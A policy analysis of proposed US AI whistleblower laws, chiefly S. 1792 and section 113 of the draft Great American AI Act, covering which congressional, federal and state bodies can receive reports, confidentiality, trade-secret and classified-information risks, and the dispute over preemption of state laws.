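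A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and enforcing one can be slow. In 2024 the HELP Committee, to which the Senate referred the AI bill, subpoenaed Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of a bankrupt hospital chain. When he did not appear, the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, but it could only refer the case to federal prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. A subpoenaed company might cooperate to avoid bad publicity, but it could also negotiate for months over what to produce.

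No Member, chair or committee can fine a company or order it to stop a release. Congress as a whole could pass a law that does either, but not in time for a launch next week. Even a hearing normally requires a week's public notice. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not move quickly. The bill itself shows how much a chair's choices matter. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the HELP chair, in support of it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The bill still appears to be waiting for a committee vote.

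A committee chair can still apply pressure quickly. If committee staff call a company privately and then ask it to preserve documents, executives may reconsider a launch they had expected no outsider to question. This depends on the chair taking an interest and on the staff understanding a technical report well enough to ask the right questions.

A federal obstruction law gives whistleblowers another reason to prefer a committee to a single Member. The law, which the UN's crime office UNODC reproduces in its database, makes it a crime to use threats to impede an inquiry by either chamber or any of its committees, normally punishable by up to five years in prison. It does not mention inquiries by individual Members. A company that threatened a witness in a committee investigation could therefore face prosecution, while one that threatened someone who had only written to her own representative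 might face just a retaliation claim.

Most people who contact Congress speak to staff. The bill, like Sarbanes-Oxley, mentions only Members and committees, but excluding the staff who handle their mail would make little sense. Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley provision with Grassley, said in a Senate speech available on govinfo that it was "intentionally written to sweep broadly". A cautious worker could address her report to the Member by name.

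Two bodies in Congress specialise in whistleblowers. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which is independent and nonpartisan, trains House staff to deal with whistleblowers safely and advises the offices that receive reports. It does not investigate companies. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for people drafting such laws, draws partly on the office's standards. The office is neither a Member nor a committee, so a worker who reports only to it may not be protected. The Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus has more than thirty members from both parties, according to Gantt. The caucus cannot hold official hearings or issue subpoenas, but each of its senators is a protected recipient, and its membership list is a reasonable guide to who might take a report seriously.

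The OpenAI episode of 2024 tested these powers at their weakest, because Grassley was in the minority. His letter drew public statements from the company and helped lead to the bill. But OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms because of press coverage, and the bill would not protect reports to journalists.

Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosures when a worker has already reported and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when official channels would be futile. Federal employees already have some protection for going straight to the public, so Gitau and colleagues are not quite right to call such a right unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some overnight flights. Public disclosure carries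 a different risk at an AI company, because a warning that explains a dangerous capability in detail could help somebody use it.

### Who has to keep the report confidential?

The bill sets no rule on how recipients must protect a worker's identity or a company's secrets, and it creates no office to receive reports. Confidentiality protections therefore depend on who receives the report.

The House has the clearest rule on revealing a whistleblower's identity. Since 2021 its code of conduct has forbidden Members and staff to knowingly and wilfully make public the name of someone who reports wrongdoing under a federal law that protects disclosures to Congress. The AI bill would be such a law. A Member may publish the name if the worker consents in writing or has already gone public. A committee chair may also publish it if two-thirds of the committee votes that doing so is in the public interest.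 Members may still publish the substance of a report, as long as it does not identify the worker.

The Senate has no equally specific rule. Under its standing rules, senators can be expelled and staff dismissed for disclosing the Senate's confidential business, including that of its committees and offices. Whether a letter to one senator counts as confidential business would depend on how the senator's office had treated it. The OpenAI whistleblowers probably wanted Grassley's office to pass their anonymous letter to the press, but a worker who does not want her evidence in the news should say so before handing it over.

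Nobody outside Congress can enforce these rules against a Member who speaks in the chamber, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects Members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in official proceedings. If a senator read a company's trade secret aloud at a hearing, the company could only ask the Senate to discipline the senator. The clause does not protect what Members say in press releases.

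Federal agencies have stricter confidentiality duties. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an agency employee who discloses a company's secrets without authorization can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to agency records, exempts trade secrets and lets law enforcement agencies withhold the names of confidential sources. The SEC also has a statutory duty not to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, but the AI bill has no equivalent provision.

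A worker cannot stay anonymous once she seeks a remedy for retaliation, even if the recipient of her report never reveals her identity, because her employer will learn of the complaint.

### Trade secrets and the "lawful act"

A report about an AI model may well contain trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret. Test results, training methods and details of safeguards could all qualify. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing trade secrets if they do so in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

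A danger that breaks no law does not meet the second condition. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier piece from Bullock and Arnold's institute, workers can currently disclose trade secrets only in confidential reports about violations.

This could undermine the most important part of the bill, which protects a worker only for a "lawful act" in providing information. Suppose an engineer sends a Senate committee a detailed test report showing that a model can plan cyberattacks. She cannot identify any law that the company has broken. The company fires her and argues as follows:

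1. The report contained trade secrets.
2. The immunity does not apply, because she was not reporting a suspected violation of law.
3. Her disclosure was therefore unlawful.
4. The bill protects only lawful acts, so the company was free to fire her.

The bill's ban on waivers might not help, because it covers contracts and company policies, while the company would be relying on a statute.

The engineer would have good replies to this argument. Accepting it would deprive the danger provision of much of its effect, since evidence of a danger will often be confidential, and courts try not to read one part of a law in a way that defeats another. The engineer could also argue that a confidential warning to Congress is not the kind of misuse trade secret law is meant to prevent. Criminal liability seems unlikely, because the federal offence of stealing trade secrets for commercial gain requires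 an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. The engineer would probably win on these points, but a worker deciding whether to report may not want to be the first to test them in court.

She can reduce the risk by consulting a lawyer. The immunity requires only a suspected violation, and the lawyer may be able to identify one, such as a false statement to investors. The immunity covers what she tells the lawyer for that purpose. She can also describe the danger without attaching code, model weights or instructions for bypassing the safeguards. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by extending the immunity to confidential reports that the AI bill protects. This modest change would not let anyone take secrets to a competitor.

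### Classified information

Most employees of AI companies do not handle classified information, but some do, through the classified testing process in the June 2026 order or their companies' defence work. The bill does not mention classified information. It protects a "lawful act", which almost certainly excludes sending classified material to someone without authority to receive it, because doing so can be a crime. Members of Congress do not need security clearances to receive such material, but their staff do, and an employee cannot lawfully send a secret test result to an ordinary office email account.

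The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 already gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a narrow route to Congress. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the worker can approach those committees directly, but only after notifying the agency and following its instructions for doing so securely.

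An urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity. A contractor who finds that an NSA system malfunctions may be able to use this route, but an engineer who learns from a classified test that her company's commercial model is dangerous might not. She could still tell a committee, without revealing classified details, that she has a concern and needs a secure way to explain it. The committee would then have to arrange one.

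## Which federal body do advocates and companies want to receive reports?

Most of the bill's supporters accept a list from which a worker can pick a regulator, a prosecutor, a member of Congress or her own manager, and have not asked Congress to choose a single federal body. The Institute for Law and AI would add one office that specialises in AI reports, and in 2025 it suggested a bureau of the Commerce Department. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants a longer list that includes state officials and sometimes the public. Companies' preferences are much less clear.

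### Many recipients

Senator Chuck Grassley's argument is mainly about Congress. In a June 2025 statement from his office, he called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the AI industry. The 22 groups that wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy that week argued that insiders, rather than regulators, have been among the first to warn about the technologies they build, often when the conduct was dangerous but still legal. They did not name an agency that should receive such warnings. An article in the National Law Review likewise calls for "comprehensive avenues to report" without naming one.

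The best reason for a long list of recipients is that a worker can bypass an agency that is indifferent or too close to the industry. In *Congress Should Do Something*, for example, Bullock (2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and doubts that the Commerce Department would treat new oversight duties as a top priority. An engineer who shared that doubt could write to a Senate committee instead of the department, or to both, and the bill would protect her either way.

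However, she has to work out who on the list would understand the report, and nobody on it is made responsible for dealing with it. A senator's office, a consumer protection lawyer and a federal prosecutor might each assume that one of the others was better placed to act. Sending the report to all three would put the company's secrets in three places. LawAI expects that many people with valuable information will not come forward by default, and that more will if the law makes reporting simpler and less uncertain.

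### One office for AI reports

LawAI wants any federal AI whistleblower law to set up a hotline or designated office to receive, process and perhaps respond to reports. Laws protecting railroad and trucking workers already direct agencies to create reporting processes. An office that handled AI reports regularly would get better at telling a serious test result from a misunderstanding, and it could store evidence on systems built for sensitive technical material. Workers would also have some assurance that their reports had reached people who could understand them.

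LawAI suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, as the office to receive reports. The Biden administration had assigned the bureau to collect information from developers of advanced models, and LawAI thought it the natural choice if the Trump administration kept those reporting requirements in some form. The principle is that reports should go to whichever agency already handles sensitive information about advanced AI. By late 2026 that could be the National Security Agency, which Bullock describes as heading the government's voluntary tests of models' cyberattack capabilities, though few engineers would think of an intelligence agency first.

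The Commerce Department has shown that it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock calls the legal authority for such decisions potentially questionable and says the government was apparently caught by surprise. An intake office might have given it earlier notice. But an engineer might hesitate to report a flaw to a department that could suddenly force her employer's main product off the market.

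LawAI also raised the possibility of protecting only reports made to the designated office, out of concern for trade secrets. If a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could acquire a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. LawAI thought a single secure channel might partly address industry's concerns, and suggested this limit as an option if AI companies worried about reports of dangers that break no law.

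The hiring example is a good reason to exclude competitors, which the bill already does, but a much weaker reason to exclude the Attorney General. Companies have a better case for keeping detailed secrets from Congress, because nobody outside Congress can punish a senator who reads them aloud at a hearing.

An exclusive office would also recreate the problem in *Digital Realty v. Somers*. A worker who told her manager first would have no protection if the company fired her before she contacted the office. Companies might regret that rule too, since it would encourage employees to go to the government before giving managers a chance to fix anything. If the office's leaders were hostile, or its budget too small to clear a backlog, workers would have nowhere else to report.

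It would be better to create the office and keep the other recipients. A worker could send detailed evidence to the office and a short summary to a senator, who could then ask the office what it was doing. LawAI's main proposal allows this because it recommends an office in every case but presents making it the only recipient as an option. LawAI's researchers also did not make an office a condition of supporting Grassley's bill, which creates none. Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025 that the bill met almost all of the institute's tests.

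The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, runs what Gitau and colleagues call the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. EU whistleblower law also protects reports made inside the company or to national authorities, and in some circumstances disclosures to the public. The comparison with the United States is limited because the AI Office has an AI law to enforce, while an American office might receive many reports about conduct that no law forbids.

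### State officials and the public

Gitau and colleagues want to add state regulators and attorneys general as recipients because states have been passing AI laws faster than Congress. They also want to protect reports about breaches of those laws, and a state regulator is the obvious recipient for such a report.

One objection to including state offices is that they vary in expertise and that each additional recipient could leak secrets. But federal trade secret law already lets people who suspect a violation of law disclose secrets in confidence to state and local officials, so Congress has accepted that state officials can be trusted with this material. Uneven expertise is a real problem, though a worker who doubts that her state's regulator would understand the report can choose another recipient.

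Gitau and colleagues' proposal on public disclosure is more contentious. It would cover a worker who goes public when nobody has acted on a report, the danger is imminent, official channels would be futile, or the worker reasonably believes that using those channels would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. It would not cover disclosures of classified information. They present the proposal partly as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while employees could still alert the public if something went wrong.

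Some evidence suggests that publicity works. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a December letter from a coalition of whistleblower groups to congressional leaders, cites Meta's internal guidelines that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. The public learned of the guidelines because someone gave documents to the media. A report to an agency might have achieved the same result, but probably more slowly.

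The condition about retaliation seems too broad. Most people who consider reporting an employer have some reason to fear retaliation, and the bill is meant to protect them when they use official channels anyway. If that fear were enough to justify going to a newspaper, the exception could apply to most whistleblowers. Limiting the condition to cases where officials are likely to ignore the report or the company is likely to destroy evidence would keep the most useful part.

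The test of whether anyone has acted would also be hard to apply. Agencies often keep investigations confidential, so a worker who hears nothing for three months cannot tell whether the agency has ignored her report or is preparing a case. An intake office could help if the law required it to tell her by a fixed date whether it had accepted the report.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broader proposal in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft, published for comment before formal introduction. Section 113 covers whistleblowers, and its recipients are almost the same as those in S. 1792: regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress and managers.

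The remedies and the complaint procedure also closely follow Grassley's bill. The two proposals differ mainly in what a worker can report.

| What the worker reports | S. 1792 | Section 113 |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of federal law involving AI | Protected | Protected |
| A danger that breaks no law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Uncertain |
| A lapse that could let someone steal a leading model | Protected | Protected only if it breaches federal law |
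| A large developer's breach of its own published safety framework | Not protected on that ground alone | Protected while the draft's framework rules are in force |

The last row follows from section 111 of the draft, which would require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking the framework would then violate federal law, so an employee could report that her company had skipped a test it had promised to run.

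Bullock considers the whistleblower section a serious defect because, on his reading, it protects only reports of federal violations. State laws, including California's, already protect most such reports, so he thinks the section adds little. His reading doesn't account for a cross-reference in Section 113, which also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

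A company would argue that those paragraphs apply only to federal employees. The worker could reply that the cross-reference would then have almost no effect, since section 113 covers employers in commerce and federal employees already have their own law. If a court agreed with her, the draft would be better than S. 1792 in one respect, because she could report a danger without waiting to see how the company responded. But a worker shouldn't have to rely on a disputed cross-reference for the most important protection in the law. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the section.

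#### What role would CAISI have?

Section 113 does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI models, but other parts of the draft would make CAISI much more powerful. It would license independent auditors, write rules for their work and receive their reports, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year. Bullock reads the draft as moving CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. A worker who reported to CAISI after these changes could argue much more confidently that she had gone to a "regulatory agency".

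The draft would also require CAISI's director to create a confidential channel for reports of "critical safety incidents" within 180 days of enactment. These incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards and a loss of control over it. Developers and any member of the public, presumably including employees, could use the channel. The director would have to restrict the reports to staff who need to see them.

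The channel would work better for companies than for whistleblowers. The director must review every report from a developer but only "may" review reports from the public. Only large developers can use a separate channel for reports about catastrophic risk, so an employee who foresees a disaster before any incident has occurred would have no channel designed for her.

Using the channel would not automatically protect an employee from retaliation either. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a model's safeguards have failed. Under the draft, it has 15 days to tell CAISI. An engineer who tells CAISI on 3 March may be reporting an incident that breaks no law, in which case she would have to rely on the disputed cross-reference for protection. If the company still hasn't told CAISI on 17 March, the missed deadline is a clear violation that she can report.

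State attorneys general could opt in to receive these incident reports, and those who did could sue developers for breaking the draft's transparency rules. A court would therefore be more likely to treat a state attorney general as a protected recipient under section 113, which, like S. 1792, uses the term "law enforcement agency" without the word "federal". The opt-in also means that a confidential report to CAISI could reach many state offices.

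CAISI's legal basis, the transparency rules and the audit rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 has no expiry date, so if CAISI were the only protected recipient, workers could be left with a right to report to an office that no longer existed.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. Trahan is a cosponsor. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among its requirements. It is unclear whether the bill keeps the whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues still cited the earlier draft when they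 compared whistleblower proposals in August, which is weak evidence that the FRONTIER Act omits the section.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### What companies have said

In June 2025, a month after S. 1792 was introduced, Bullock and Arnold observed that it had met no substantial pushback from industry, but warned that opponents could still emerge. They also noted that two commentators usually wary of regulation, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as California's SB 53. This suggests that even some opponents of stricter AI rules accept protections for AI whistleblowers. It does not show that either man endorsed S. 1792 or preferred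 a particular federal recipient for reports.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. The act protects reports to California's Attorney General, to managers and to "a federal authority", without specifying which one. Anthropic endorsed the act as a whole, so the endorsement is weak evidence of which federal body the company would want to receive reports.

OpenAI came closer to addressing the subject in 2024, when it said that company policy protected reports to government agencies at every level. That would include the state regulators that Gitau and colleagues want to add. But OpenAI was describing its own policy during a controversy, not proposing legislation.

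OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments. Lehane's endorsement concerned audits, so it does not show whether OpenAI would support section 113 or who it thinks should receive an employee's warning.

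None of these statements names a preferred federal recipient, and what Google and Meta would choose is unclear. Companies worried about trade secrets would have reason to favour a single secure office, but this is an inference from their interests. They would also benefit if the law protected only reports made to that office, because fewer reports would be protected.

### Why supporters refused to trade the bill for preemption

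The December 2025 coalition strongly supported S. 1792 but opposed any deal that exchanged it for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The National Whistleblower Center led the signatories, who also included Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Five of the ten organisations had signed the June letter supporting Grassley's bill.

A trade of this kind was plausible. Obernolte had introduced the House companion to S. 1792 while leading the effort to preempt state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption proposal earlier in 2025, but its supporters were still looking for another way to pass preemption.

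The coalition gave several reasons for its refusal. State AI laws set the standards that define much of what an employee can report. State whistleblower statutes protect people who report breaches, as do court-made rules in 47 states against firing someone for reasons that offend public policy. The coalition argued that if Congress removed the AI laws, workers would have a right to report violations of laws that no longer existed. Preemption could also remove SB 53's protection for employees who warn of catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.

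The only violations S. 1792 covers are breaches of federal law, so removing state AI laws would not reduce the violations employees could report under it. The bill also protects reports of dangers that involve no violation. Both points weaken the coalition's argument that preemption would leave employees with fewer violations to report and so stop the bill from reaching its full potential. Workers would still lose some of their separate protection under state law, and state officials would lose rules they could enforce after receiving a report. Those losses are serious enough to justify the coalition's refusal.

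The Great American AI Act addresses one of the coalition's complaints, that advocates of preemption offered no federal standards in return. The draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and replace some of them with federal rules. According to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another signatory of the June letter, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake".

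The effect on whistleblowers is hard to predict. California's general whistleblower statute would survive because the draft exempts laws of general applicability, and the statute would protect employees who reported breaches of the new federal rules. SB 53's own whistleblower provisions are less likely to survive. A court might classify them as employment law and leave them in force, or it might treat them as part of a law that specifically regulates AI development. In the second case, a Californian who warned of a catastrophic but lawful risk would lose a clear protection and have to rely on section 113's cross-reference.

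Bullock would accept preemption limited to the state laws that the federal rules replace. He thinks the draft's wording probably goes further, and considers it harmful on balance as written. Adding the danger provision from S. 1792 to section 113 would remove one of the coalition's main objections, but it would not restore the state rules that a worker's report might help enforce.
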